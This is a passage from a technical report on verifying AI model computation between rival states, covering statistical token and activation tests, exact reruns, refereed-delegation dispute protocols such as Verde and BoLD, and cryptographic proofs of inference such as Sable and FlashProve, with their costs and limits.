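A verifier can estimate this distribution by simulation, without using hundreds of machines. Karvonen and colleagues describe a method that adds small random errors to the verifier's logits, picks a token with the same seed, and repeats this 1,000 times. The share of trials that produce the prover's token is an estimate of that token's fixed-seed probability.

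### Comparing activations

Tokens carry limited information, because a degraded model usually picks the same token as the original. Karvonen and colleagues therefore designed a second test that compares activations, the intermediate values inside the model. A current model has thousands of these per token, so sending them all would take too much data. Instead, the prover multiplies its list of activations a by a random matrix P, which both sides generate from a shared seed, and sends the much shorter list f = Pa. The verifier does the same with its own activations and computes the distance between the two short lists:

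d = √(Σ (f_i − f̂_i)²)

Random matrices of this kind approximately preserve distances, so if the activations differ a lot, the short lists usually do too.

The activation test shows that the agreed model processed the text, but not that it wrote the text. A prover could write an answer with a model that uses less computing, then run the answer through the agreed model to get the right activations. This could save a lot of computing if the first model uses little enough, because processing a finished text is three to five times faster than generating it. That figure comes from Karvonen and colleagues, although they argue that the prover wouldn't save any computing. The token test would catch the substitution, because the first model's tokens wouldn't fit the seed. They recommend using both tests where confidence matters most.

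### What the two tests detect

Karvonen and colleagues tested three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters on 2,000 prompts. The honest runs used A100 or H200 GPUs, one or four at a time, and two serving programs. The dishonest runs each changed one thing:

- quantized weights, rounded to 4 bits instead of 16 to save memory
- a KV cache in 8 bits instead of 16
- a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0
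- a different seed

For the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the prover's token matched the verifier's own choice at the following rates. The verifier used one H200 and vLLM.

| Prover's run | Matching tokens |
|---|---|
| Honest, same setup as the verifier | over 99% |
| Wrong temperature, H200 | 99% |
| Honest, A100 | 97% |
| 8-bit cache, H200 | 96% |
| Honest, H200 with a different serving program | 95% |
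| 4-bit weights, H200 | 93% |
| Wrong seed, H200 | 85% |

Even with the wrong seed, most tokens match, because the model often assigns one token a far higher probability than any other. The token test therefore needs many tokens. The table also shows that no match-rate threshold could accept every honest run and reject every dishonest one.

The scores contain more information than the match rate but have the same problem. The next table shows how well the tests performed on this model with the verifier's limit set to accept at least 99% of honest batches. A value of 1 means perfect detection, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

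| Change | Token test, 300 tokens | Token test, 1,000 | Token test, 10,000 | Activation test, 1 token | Activation test, 4 | Activation test, 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 8-bit cache | 0.59 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Wrong seed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Wrong temperature | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

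The paper recommends batches of 5,000 to 10,000 tokens for the token test and says the activation test can detect problems with as little as one token. But the activation test needs two to four tokens to detect 4-bit weights reliably while keeping the false-positive rate below 1%. It can't detect a wrong seed or temperature, since neither affects the activations for a given text.

The token test missed the wrong temperature because both GPU types counted as honest. When the prover and the verifier used the same H200 setup, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it. Karvonen and colleagues left the second serving program out of their main results for this model because its runs differed from the verifier's about as much as runs with an 8-bit cache did. Which differences count as honest is partly a policy decision, and two rival states would have to negotiate it.

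The same team ran the token test on five companies that offered Llama 3.1 8B to the public. The test used greedy decoding, which needs no seed. Groq, which designs its own chips, scored close to the 16-bit reference, so a tolerance can work across chip makers. Three companies scored worse than the 8-bit version. At least two of them used an older prompt template, which probably explains much of the difference. A failed check therefore shows that the prover's setup differs from the agreed one, which can happen without cheating.

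### Error limits for each operation

Yao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *TAO*, apply tolerances inside the model, to each operation such as a matrix multiplication. They use two kinds of limit. The theoretical one comes from the mathematics of rounding. If a chip adds n numbers one after another, its error is at most

γ · (|x_1| + … + |x_n|), where γ = (n − 1)u / (1 − (n − 1)u)

and u is the largest relative error of a single rounding, 2^-24 in FP32. For 4,097 numbers whose absolute values add up to 100, the limit is about 0.024. If the rounding errors are independent and average out to zero, a limit of about 0.0015 holds with a probability of at least 99.93%.

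To set the empirical limits, the team ran 50 inputs through each model on four types of NVIDIA GPU and recorded how much the results of each operation differed between GPUs. The limits are three times the largest differences. For the two language models, the measured differences were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical limits.

A dispute between a prover and a challenger goes as follows:

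1. The prover commits to its output.
2. The challenger reruns the model and objects if the outputs differ by more than the empirical limits.
3. The two sides repeatedly split the computation until they find a single operation whose output exceeds these limits although both accept its inputs.
4. If the prover's result for this operation breaks the theoretical limit, the prover loses.
5. Otherwise, the members of a committee recompute the operation and vote on whether the result meets the empirical limits.

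The search in step 3 needs tolerances because honest runs on different GPUs may differ within their first few operations. The search takes the challenger about as much computing as another forward pass. The committee needs an honest majority, which rival states may find hard to arrange, since a committee with equal numbers from both sides could split evenly.

A dishonest prover might try to change the final answer by adding a small error to every operation, keeping each error within its limit. Yao and colleagues used an optimization algorithm to look for such errors. The algorithm succeeded in up to 2.4% of attempts on Qwen3-8B under the stricter theoretical limit, but failed in all 1,250 attempts on each of three models under the empirical limits.

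This result offers limited reassurance because the attacks rarely aimed at a close runner-up. In the easiest group of attacks on Qwen3-8B, the target token's logit typically started about 18 below the top one. The errors reduced this gap by 0.77 on average, or by 2.05 with limits three times as wide. Neither reduction was nearly enough to make the target the top token, but either might be enough when the top two logits are 0.1 apart, as they could be for a borderline satellite image. The paper suggests a fixed rule for choosing between nearly tied tokens, but the gap could still be small enough for the rule to apply in one honest run and not in another.

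Honest runs triggered no disputes in 1,000 trials per model, which is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 0.3%. The experiments used FP32 with TF32 turned off, and the theoretical limits assume standard rounding, so services that use 16-bit formats and matrix units would need new limits. New chips or kernels may also require new measurements.

### Tolerance or exact agreement

Karvonen and colleagues accept that exact comparison is simpler when both sides use the same hardware and software, but they favour tolerances because real services run on several types of GPU with custom kernels. Their token test works with an unmodified serving program. The verifier needs the weights, the seed and the rule for picking tokens, but not a record of batch sizes or an emulator of the prover's chip.

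Cankaya objects that statistical checks can limit unexplained variation but can't eliminate it. A dishonest prover can use such variation to hide information or work. If honest runs match exactly, the verifier can demand an explanation for every bit that differs.

Exact comparison is also better at catching rare cheating. Suppose a prover uses 4-bit weights for one answer in 1,000. The token test will miss this if it averages over all the answers, because the dishonest one hardly affects the average. If the verifier tests each answer separately with a false-positive rate of 1%, it will flag about ten honest answers and at most one dishonest one. An exact rerun would flag only the dishonest answer, unless hardware faults changed others.

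A verifier can combine the two methods by screening many answers with the token test and rerunning the suspicious ones exactly. It should also exactly rerun a random sample of the answers that passed, because the tolerance may hide variation in them. Exact reruns require the prover to record its batch sizes and software versions from the start. If the verifier can neither obtain nor emulate a chip, a tolerance check may be the only kind of rerun available.

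## Finding the step where two computations diverge

When two exact runs disagree, at least one of them is wrong, but the digests don't show which. The simplest remedy is replication, in which more parties run the same program and the result that most of them get is accepted. Alves and colleagues describe a service that settles challenges this way, with the operator keeping its deposit only if at least two-thirds of the committee's votes confirm the output. A single honest member can detect fraud but can't punish it alone. An honest operator loses its deposit if just over a third of the committee lies, and if most members tell the same lie, their false output replaces the true one.

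In refereed delegation, a referee with little computing power settles a disagreement between two parties by rerunning only one step on which they differ. Because the protocol needs only one honest party, two rival states can use it without agreeing on extra voters, which they would need to settle a disagreement by majority vote. In *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011), a client with a weak computer gives the same job to several servers and can work out the correct answer as long as at least one of them is honest. The paper's prototype, Quin, handled ordinary Windows programs on commercial cloud servers.

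### Narrowing a dispute to one step

The method treats a computation as a series of states:

S_0 → S_1 → … → S_n, where S_i = F(S_{i−1})

A state contains everything the program needs to continue, such as the contents of its memory, and F is the rule that turns one state into the next. Suppose two parties agree on the starting state S_0 but report different final states. Then at some step they agree on the state before it and disagree on the state after it. Since F always gives the same output for the same input, at most one party is right about that step. The referee runs that step once and rejects any party that reported a different result.

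The referee can find the step by repeatedly halving the disputed stretch. Suppose the run has eight steps. The parties compare digests of their states after step 4, and these match, so the computations diverge in the second half. The digests after step 6 differ, but those after step 5 match, so the referee reruns step 6.

Halving takes 20 rounds to find the step where two million-step runs diverge, because 2^20 is slightly more than a million. If each party instead sends 100 evenly spaced digests per round, the disputed stretch shrinks from a million steps to 10,000, then to 100, then to one, so three rounds are enough. Each party sends 300 digests instead of about 20, but 300 SHA-256 digests total less than 10 kilobytes. Two governments that need a day to answer each message would save more than two weeks.

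This only works if honest parties get identical bits. Otherwise the search needs tolerances, as in the dispute procedure by Yao and colleagues.

### Committing to the whole history

A party that has committed only to its final state can make up the intermediate ones during the search. If its final state is false, this won't help it beat an honest opponent, because at least one step between the true starting state and the false final one must be wrong. But it can decide where to put the false step after seeing how the search is going. *BoLD* (Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues, 2024) points out that a party can also back the correct result and then lose on purpose by giving a false midpoint. An honest participant therefore can't rely on others who back the same result.

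A Merkle tree prevents such changes. With four states, a party hashes each state to get h_1, h_2, h_3 and h_4. It then hashes these in pairs:

h_12 = H(h_1, h_2) and h_34 = H(h_3, h_4)

root = H(h_12, h_34)

The party publishes only the root. If the referee later asks for the third state, the party sends that state with h_4 and h_12. The referee hashes the state, combines the result with h_4, combines that with h_12, and checks whether it gets the published root. To substitute another state, the party would have to find different data with the same hash, which nobody knows how to do.

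The proof stays short even for long histories. With a million states, it is 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. If the root covers the whole history, a party can give only one answer to each question in the search. Any other participant who has run the same computation can give that answer too, so honest parties can take over from each other without trusting each other.

### Verde's search through a training run

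Refereed delegation was designed for ordinary processors, whose steps are tiny, but a single step in training an AI model changes billions of weights. Verde, the protocol by Arun and colleagues, therefore searches first for the training step at which the two parties' computations diverged, then for the operation within that step. The referee has the model, the initial weights and the training data, but lacks the computing power to train the model.

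In phase one, the state consists of the weights and the optimizer state, a set of running averages that the training program uses to calculate how much to change each weight. With Adam, a common training method, the optimizer state is twice as large as the weights. Hashing both took about 15 seconds for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on a computer with an Apple M3 chip. At that speed, hashing after every step of a 100,000-step run would take more than 17 days.

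The parties therefore save only a limited number of checkpoints, say 20. They send the referee the hashes, and the referee picks out the first interval in which they diverge. Each party goes back to its last checkpoint before the disagreement, reruns that interval and saves 20 more closely spaced checkpoints. They repeat this until the interval contains a single training step. With N checkpoints per level, the share of the training run that each party has to recompute is

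1/N + 1/N² + 1/N³ + … = 1/(N − 1)

With 20 checkpoints, the reruns take about 5.3% as long as the original run. If the original run took 60 days, the first rerun takes three days and all the later ones together take less than four hours. With 100 checkpoints, the share falls to about 1%, but the parties need more storage. Arun and colleagues estimate a few hundred gigabytes for 20 checkpoints of the eight-billion-parameter model and a few terabytes for 100. These estimates cover only the weights, but resuming training also requires the optimizer state. With Adam, that roughly triples the storage, to about 1.9 terabytes for 20 checkpoints.

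The reruns also let an honest party discover a hardware fault. If its chip made a one-off error during the original run, rerunning the disputed interval will produce its opponent's hash instead of its own original one. The party can then concede before the referee has to decide.

Phase two uses the computation graph, a map of all the operations in the training step and the data that flows between them. It includes the forward pass, the backward pass (which works out how each weight affects the error) and the update of the weights. The parties put the operations in an agreed order. For each one, they write an entry that contains:

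- the type of operation and its settings
- the operations that supply its inputs and receive its outputs
- a hash of every input
- a hash of every output

Each party hashes the entries and sends the referee the list of hashes. The checkpoint hash from phase one is the root of a Merkle tree over these entries, so the referee can check that neither party has changed its account between the phases. The referee then asks both parties to reveal the first entry on which they differ, and its next step depends on the difference.

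If the entries describe different operations or connections, the referee compares them with the agreed model, which settles the matter without any computation.

If an input hash differs, the referee checks where the input came from. If the input is a weight from the starting checkpoint, the referee asks for a Merkle proof, which only the honest party can supply. If it is the output of an earlier operation, the referee looks up the output hash in that operation's entry. The parties already agree on that entry, because the disputed one is the first on which they differ.

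If only an output hash differs, the referee gets the inputs from the parties, checks them against the agreed hashes, runs the operation and rejects any party whose output differs from its own. According to Arun and colleagues, this takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. They say the largest operation in most language models is the comparison of keys and queries in attention. The referee can split it into multiplications of a matrix by a single list of numbers, each of which needs only dozens of megabytes of memory.

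The same procedure works for inference, with a forward pass in place of a training step. For both, the method at least doubles the total computation, because two parties have to do all the work even if they never disagree. They also have to use software that gives them bit-for-bit identical results, such as RepOps, which so far does this only when each party runs the program on a single GPU, while large training runs use thousands.

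Verde's guarantee fails if every party is dishonest. If they all report different false results, the referee will reject all but one, and the client will accept that one. If they all report the same false result, there is no dispute for the referee to settle. Parties that rent computers from the same data centre, or use the same faulty software, can also agree on a wrong result without meaning to. Two rival states are less likely to collude, but they may share an interest in some omissions, such as the model overlooking military data centres.

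### Dispute games on blockchains

The largest working versions of refereed delegation are on blockchains. A blockchain such as Ethereum is a public ledger kept by many computers, each of which repeats every transaction, so computing on it is expensive. A rollup processes transactions elsewhere and posts a claim about the result to Ethereum. In an optimistic rollup, the claim takes effect unless someone challenges it before a deadline. If someone does, a program on Ethereum referees the search and checks the step where the search ends.

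*Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (Berger, Felten and colleagues, 2025) puts the value held by the three leading optimistic rollups, Arbitrum, Base and Optimism, at more than $30 billion in February 2025. Base's *Fault Proof* describes how its protocol narrows a dispute to one processor instruction, which Ethereum then settles. Optimism's *op-challenger* lists an April 2026 release with security fixes for rollups that let anyone take part in disputes.

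Arbitrum's original protocol, deployed in 2020, gave each party a chess clock that ran only during its turn. A party that ran out of time lost, so a dishonest party could not avoid defeat by falling silent. But an honest party might also run out of time if an attacker kept that party's messages off Ethereum. Berger and colleagues report a widely held view that such an attack could last at most seven days before Ethereum's users changed the software to exclude the attacker. The leading rollups therefore set the deadline at about a week. Arbitrum currently allows 6.4 days for a challenge, and a dispute adds at most another 6.4 days.

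An attacker could also bribe the computers that assemble Ethereum's blocks to leave out the honest party's moves. Berger and colleagues work out how much this would cost. In their simplest model, the deadline allows T blocks, the defender has to get N moves accepted, and each block goes to the higher bidder. The defender divides its budget D evenly and offers D/N each time. To stop it, the attacker has to win T − N + 1 blocks at that price or more, so it needs a budget A of at least

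A = D · (T − N + 1) / N

Ethereum produces a block every 12 seconds, or about 46,080 in 6.4 days. If the defender needs 50 moves, the attacker must spend about 920 times as much. A defender with $10,000 could hold off an attacker with $9 million. A long deadline therefore protects a poor party against a rich one, but it also delays the decision.

Arbitrum's original protocol had a more serious weakness. Each party could take part in only one dispute at a time, which let an attacker cause delays. Suppose an attacker controls ten parties, one that backs a false result and nine that back the correct one. The attacker arranges for the first party to face the other nine before it faces an honest opponent, and each of the nine loses as slowly as possible. Alvarez and colleagues estimate the delay at about two challenge periods per party, or 128 days for ten parties with today's deadline. Because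 of this attack, Arbitrum allowed only a selected group of well-known parties to take part.

BoLD, which Arbitrum launched on its main network on 12 February 2025, removes this weakness by using Merkle commitments to the whole history. Disputes are now between histories instead of participants. If an honest participant drops out, or an accomplice stops defending the correct history, anyone else can make the next move, so participants can no longer cause delays by losing on purpose.

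Attackers could still flood the system with false claims, so participants have to pay deposits. Arbitrum's documentation recommends 3,600 ETH for posting a claim, or about $9.2 million at the exchange rate it uses, and a further 555 and 79 ETH at the finer levels of a dispute. The loser forfeits its deposits. Arbitrum estimates that attackers would have to spend $6.46 for every dollar defenders spend. The deposits are high partly because delays are costly. In October 2024, holding up all $3.4 billion on Arbitrum for a week would have cost its users about $3.27 million in lost returns at 5% a year.

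The amounts at stake show that people trust these systems, but they are weak evidence that the dispute game works under attack. *AIP*, the proposal to adopt BoLD, said that no challenges were expected. It also noted that Arbitrum's Security Council, a group with emergency powers, can step in at the end of a dispute to make sure the correct result wins. According to Bankless' *Arbitrum's BoLD Journey Forward*, the council can override any decision. Researchers still disagree about the designs. *Fraud Proofs Are Broken* argues that BoLD and two competing protocols remain vulnerable to attackers with many fake identities. *The Dave Fraud-Proof Algorithm* replies with a protocol meant to let one honest party with a laptop and a small deposit win against any number of opponents.

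The software around a dispute game can fail too. The Block's *Truebit's native token TRU plunges 99.9% after $26 million exploit* (2026) reports that Truebit, an early blockchain system based on refereed delegation, lost about $26 million in January 2026. Halborn's *Explained* traces the theft to an old program, unrelated to the dispute game, that miscalculated the price of Truebit's tokens.

Two states would avoid some of these problems. They know who the participants are, so neither can add fake ones. Rival states also have a reason to check each other, so they would hardly need a reward for doing it. On a blockchain where nobody cheats, checking wastes money, but if everyone stops checking, cheating becomes profitable. Arbitrum calls this the verifier's dilemma and suggests that future versions of BoLD could reward participants for checking.

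### A referee for two states

A rollup can use Ethereum as its referee because both sides of a dispute accept Ethereum's decisions. Two rival states may have no authority they both accept, but the referee only has to settle one step, and the states can make that step small enough that neither has to trust anyone else to compute it.

In use A, where both states run a shared model on the same satellite images, the model from the earlier estimate needs about 2 × 10^14 operations per image. This amounts to 10^14 multiplications, each followed by an addition. Seven rounds with 100 digests each reduce a dispute of this size to a single multiplication and addition:

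new sum = old sum + weight × input

Suppose both states agree that the old sum is 1.5, the weight is 0.25 and the input is 3. One reports a new sum of 2.25 and the other reports 2.5. Anyone can check this by hand. FP32 numbers have up to 24 significant binary digits, which makes the calculation tedious but no harder in principle.

Verde stops earlier, at a whole operation, and uses a single hash for each block of data. To narrow the disagreement further, the states would have to put each number into a Merkle tree, so that either could prove the value of one number without sharing the rest. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a proof for one weight takes 24 hashes. The states would also have to agree on the exact order of the additions and on the rounding rule.

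Isolating the disputed step settles the dispute only if the states agree on how to determine its correct result. For integers, or ordinary floating-point units that follow IEEE 754, a public standard or a rule agreed in advance determines that result. On a matrix unit, the smallest step is an instruction that adds several products at once under rules that the maker may not publish, so the states would first have to accept a common description of the chip, such as the simulators discussed earlier.

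Checking the hashes takes more work than checking the sum, but even an old computer can do it in a fraction of a second. The states could jointly build a device that only computes hashes and carries out one multiplication and addition. It would be far easier to inspect than a GPU. In use A, though, they don't need one. They can publish the disputed numbers and the Merkle proofs, and any government, university or newspaper can repeat the calculation on a machine of its choice and see whether a state is wrong to reject the result.

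Someone still has to record who committed to what and when. Yao and colleagues use Ethereum for this, but explain that their protocol doesn't need a blockchain, only a coordinator that stores the commitments so that nobody can alter them unnoticed, enforces deadlines and holds deposits. Two states could give the first two jobs to an international organization. If each side signs its messages and keeps copies, the organization can't forge a message, though it could fail to pass one on. Ethereum would be awkward as the referee because it has no built-in floating-point arithmetic, as Arun and colleagues note. A contract would have to imitate it with integers, which is more practical for one multiplication than for a whole matrix.

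### What the opened step reveals

In use A, both states already have the model and the images, so they can show each other any step without revealing anything new. In use B, the prover keeps its weights and its customers' data private, so the second run takes place in a secure facility. The search then compares the facility's record with the prover's.

An outside referee learns more when the disputed step is larger. A step that requires sending it a whole 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix reveals almost 17 million weights. An eight-billion-parameter model has about as many weights as 500 such matrices, so a verifier that could provoke 500 well-chosen disputes could copy the model. If the parties narrow each dispute to a single multiplication, the verifier would need billions of disputes. An agreement that allows larger steps should therefore limit the number of disputes or penalize false challenges.

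Hashes can also reveal information to anyone who can guess their inputs. BoLD uses commitments that don't hide their contents, which is harmless when all the data is public. But in use B, a verifier could hash a suspected customer question and see whether it appears in the record. The prover should add a secret random number to each item before hashing it, as with the short outputs in the satellite case. This doesn't hide the structure of the computation graph, which could reveal how the model is built. Alves and colleagues encrypt the disputed data and let committee members decrypt it only inside protected hardware, but both sides then have to trust the hardware's maker.

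### When one side stops answering

On a blockchain, a party that misses its deadline automatically loses the dispute and its deposit. No program can impose that penalty on a state. A program can only show that no answer arrived, perhaps because the network failed, the state feared revealing secrets, or it knew it would lose.

The states can make it less likely that one of them misses a deadline for innocent reasons. The deadline should leave enough time to rerun the disputed interval, which could take days for a long training run, and each side should have several channels for delivering its answer. A total time budget, like that of a chess clock, would let a state take longer over a difficult round without letting it delay every round.

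In use A, a state that stops answering does little harm, because the other state can publish its whole record and any third country with suitable computers can repeat the run. In use B, only the prover has the data, so it can stop the check by not answering. A cheating prover could answer every question until the search neared the false step, then stop. The agreement must treat a missed deadline as seriously as a lost dispute, because otherwise a cheating prover will always do better by not answering.

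## Cryptographic proof in place of a rerun

In use B, a rerun needs the prover's weights and its customers' data, so it has to happen in a secure facility. With a cryptographic proof, the prover runs the model and generates the proof on its own machines. It then sends the verifier a file showing that a committed model produces a certain output from a certain input. The verifier can check the file without a GPU or the weights.

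A proof system must be complete, meaning an honest prover can convince the verifier of any true statement, and sound, meaning a dishonest prover has almost no chance of getting a false statement accepted. Checking a succinct proof takes far less work than repeating the computation. A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing except that the statement is true, so the weights, the input or both can stay secret.

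### How a neural network becomes provable

Most proof systems can't handle floating-point numbers directly. They work with integers modulo a prime p, keeping only the remainder after dividing by p. Engineers therefore first convert the model to integers, as tritify does for exact reruns. The system described in *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses p = 2,130,706,433.

A dishonest prover could exploit the use of remainders. For example, 5 × 7 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 17, so a check that compares only remainders modulo 17 would accept 1 as the product. Sable prevents this by also proving that the numbers stay below p. A sum in a linear layer contains at most 2^15 products of 8-bit numbers, so it stays below 2^29, which is about a quarter of p.

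To prove a matrix multiplication, the prover uses a method called sum-check. Suppose it claims that 2 × 3 + 5 × 1 = 11. The first factors are 2 and 5, and the line a(t) = 2 + 3t passes through them at t = 0 and t = 1. The line b(t) = 3 − 2t does the same for 3 and 1. The prover multiplies the two lines and sends the result:

g(t) = 6 + 5t − 6t²

The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 11. It then picks a random t, say 10, and checks that g(10) = a(10) × b(10), which holds because −544 = 32 × (−17). If the prover had claimed 12, it would have had to send a different quadratic. Two different quadratics agree for at most two values of t, so a random choice among billions would almost certainly expose the false claim.

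Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of 4,096 products takes 12 rounds. The verifier can check all the entries of a matrix product at once by combining them into one number with random coefficients.

At the end, the verifier still needs one value from each of the two matrices, like a(10) and b(10) in the example. One matrix contains the layer's input, so its value becomes a claim about the previous layer, which the next sum-check tests. The proof works backwards in this way from the answer until it reaches the prompt. The other matrix contains the weights, and its value has to come from the prover's commitment. A plain hash of the weights isn't enough, because a(10) isn't one of the numbers in the list. Sable uses an error-correcting code to double the length of each column of weights, so that any two different columns differ in more than half of their places. It puts the encoded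 columns in a Merkle tree, and the verifier checks 153 randomly chosen places.

Rounding, exponentials and other nonlinear steps use lookup tables, which list every permitted input with its output. The prover has to show that every pair it used is in the table. Suppose, to keep things simple, that the table contains single numbers and the prover looked up 3, 3 and 5. It then reports how often it used each entry, and the verifier tests the following equation at a random Z:

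1/(Z − 3) + 1/(Z − 3) + 1/(Z − 5) = 2/(Z − 3) + 1/(Z − 5)

If the prover uses a number outside the table, the left side contains a term with no match on the right. But p copies of such a term add up to zero modulo p, so the test works only for fewer than p lookups. A Sable proof for 4,096 tokens makes about 108 billion lookups, roughly 50 times p, so it splits them into 103 groups.

The prover derives each random number by hashing everything it has put in the proof up to that point, so it can't know the number before committing to that content. The verifier therefore doesn't have to be present to choose the numbers, and anyone can check the finished proof later.

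### The proof concerns the integer model

Converting a model to integers changes its output. Solberg's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B agreed with the bf16 original on the most likely token at only 86.3% of the positions in a test text. Tritify, which uses about 19 bits per number where Sable mostly uses 8, came much closer to its own original. Solberg's version lost less on two standard tests than the token figure suggests, scoring 81.8% on multiple-choice questions and 88.0% on school mathematics, compared with 83.2% and 88.6% for the original. Solberg traced about a third of the loss in predictive accuracy to the use of 8-bit queries and keys in attention. Using 12 bits there would add an estimated 30–68% to the proving time.

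A company that serves the original model but proves the integer version would often be unable to prove its honest answers, so it has to serve the integer version, which needn't be slow. Solberg's server generated 27.5 tokens per second for a single user, slightly more than a standard server running the model in an 8-bit floating-point format. With 32 users at once, it reached 79% of the standard server's speed.

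In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) proposes letting companies keep their floating-point models. The prover would record the computation as it happens and prove only a random sample of operations, allowing a tolerance for each one's rounding errors. Yao and colleagues had noted that existing proof systems didn't support such tolerances. Under Song's default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation in every answer and still pass. Lowering this limit to a tenth of the computation would make the proof take about 6.6 times as much work. In the main test, a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds.

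### What proofs cost

Early systems gave proofs a reputation for being impractical. In 2024, zkLLM needed 803 seconds to prove one forward pass of a 13-billion-parameter Llama model over 2,048 tokens. Arun and colleagues estimated in 2025 that producing a proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as running the program. *ZKTorch* (2025), a general tool for converting models, took 599 seconds for GPT-2 (about 0.1 billion parameters), down from an hour for its predecessor.

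Karvonen and colleagues repeat an even higher estimate, extrapolated from zkLLM's figures, in which proving a 2,000-token answer takes 18 days and the commitment takes another 23. This estimate is far too high because it multiplies the time for a whole pass by the number of tokens. A prover can cover the finished text in a single pass, as a tolerance check does, and has to commit to the weights only once per model.

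The best 2026 results are much better. FlashProve, from the AI company Anthropic, proves inference for Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters but uses only about 16 billion for each token. The figures below come from Solberg, except for the size of zkLLM's proof, which comes from *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026).

| System | Model | Tokens | Proving time on one GPU | Proof size | Hides the weights |
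|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | LLaMA-2-13B | 2,048 | 803 s | under 200 kB | yes |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick | 24 texts of 1,024 | 223 s | 18.8 MB per text | yes |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 | 92.5 s | 141 MB | no |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5-32B | 16,384 | 397.5 s | 362 MB | no |

The systems prove different things. By default, a FlashProve proof covers only the token that follows the text, while a Sable proof covers every token of the answer. Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per parameter and token, but part of the speedup comes from using a newer GPU and part from not hiding the weights.

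A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as Solberg's own server needs for the same text, and about 90 times as long as a standard 8-bit server. Song puts FlashProve at 71 to 93 times the time a standard server needs to read the text. The estimate by Arun and colleagues is therefore about two orders of magnitude too high for these systems. At cloud prices, proving 4,096 tokens with Sable costs 6.4 cents. Xia and colleagues also list a company, Attestable, that claims to prove 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-parameter model, but the only source is the company's blog.

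Checking a proof requires little equipment, but it isn't always fast. When *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) ran zkLLM on a seven-billion-parameter model, the check took 2.36 seconds. Sable's verifier takes 18.8 seconds on one processor core, mostly because much of it is written in Python. A GPU with the weights could reprocess the same text in about 1.3 seconds. But the proof's advantage grows with the length of the text. A text four times as long takes 4.3 times as long to prove and only 2.1 times as long to check.

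### Keeping the weights secret

Every proof reveals some of the data behind the commitment, so a short commitment alone doesn't keep the weights secret. Each Sable proof reveals 153 random entries from the roughly 4.2 million in each stretched column of weights. The stretched column is twice as long as the original, so half of its entries are enough to reconstruct the weights. A verifier would have that half after about 19,000 proofs, so Solberg recommends the system only for models whose weights are already public.

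A zero-knowledge system mixes random numbers into the data so that the opened places reveal nothing. FlashProve does this, but the prover needs a new commitment after at most 688,127 batches.

Even with zero-knowledge proofs, a prover's failure to produce one can leak information. Song points out that if the integer and floating-point models give different results on certain hidden inputs, each failure reveals something about those inputs to the verifier. A verifier that can ask many questions could exploit this.

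### Choosing between a proof and a rerun

In use A, the two states have little reason to produce proofs, because each can simply rerun the model. A proof could still convince a third country without suitable chips.

In use B, secrecy is the main argument for a proof. The verifier never needs access to the weights or the customers' questions, so the two sides don't have to build and guard a facility that both trust. The verifier also doesn't have to match the prover's chips, so it doesn't need the prover's GPU, an emulator or a record of batch sizes.

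The extra computing matters less if the prover has to prove only a sample. In Cankaya's example, the verifier checks 3,200 texts of 6,000 tokens each per day. At Sable's speed of about 23 milliseconds per token, proving that many tokens for a 32-billion-parameter model would take five GPUs running all day. If proving time grows in proportion to parameter count, the 100-billion-parameter model in Cankaya's example would need about 15. Making the proofs zero-knowledge would take more computing.

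*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) further reduces the computation needed by proving only randomly chosen layers, and has done so for a model with 70 billion parameters, though in a single run. The guarantee is weaker, because a prover that cheats in one layer may go undetected.

A proof replaces trust in a facility with trust in mathematics and software. Solberg estimates the chance of forging a Sable proof at about one in 10^31 per attempt, counting the extra hashing that each attempt requires. A forged proof is much more likely to pass because of a bug in the verifier's program. In one test, Solberg removed a single range check from the program, and it accepted a forged proof that it normally rejects. Anthropic has had a computer check the mathematical proof that FlashProve's protocol is secure, but its developers have only tested the programs that implement the protocol. Each state should therefore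 write its own verifier, which is much easier than building a chip. Both states can then check the same file.

Some proof systems also need public parameters made from a secret number, and anyone who keeps that number can forge proofs. *Seal, Then Sample* uses such a system, with parameters generated locally for testing. Rival states would have to generate the parameters jointly, so that neither learns the secret, or choose a hash-based system like Sable.

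An honest prover can fail with either method. If a chip makes an error while computing the proof, the prover can discover this by checking its own proof, and then start again. But if the error was in the original answer, the prover can't prove that answer or pass a rerun. With Sable, an honest prover can also fail because the integer model is undefined when an intermediate value grows too large. This never happened in Solberg's tests on about 3.5 million tokens of ordinary text and 160 sequences designed to cause trouble, but somebody who knows the weights could search for an input that triggers it. A prover with secret weights could also falsely claim that it had happened, so an agreement would have to treat a missing proof like a missed deadline in a dispute.

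### What a valid proof certifies

Like a matching exact rerun, a valid proof of a complete run certifies that this program, with these weights and this input, gives this output. Proofs about training vary more in what they certify. According to Xia and colleagues, some systems prove every weight update, while *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves only that a committed model reaches a claimed score on inputs an auditor chooses.

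The parties have to define the program and the input carefully. If a company secretly adds instructions before a customer's question, the proof has to cover the whole text, or it concerns a different input from the one the model received. If the rules don't say when an answer ends, the company can cut it short. FlashProve accepts a shortened answer as complete, while Sable also proves that the model stopped where it should have. If the weights are secret, the commitment shows that the same model gave all the answers, but the verifier needs other evidence that the model is permitted.

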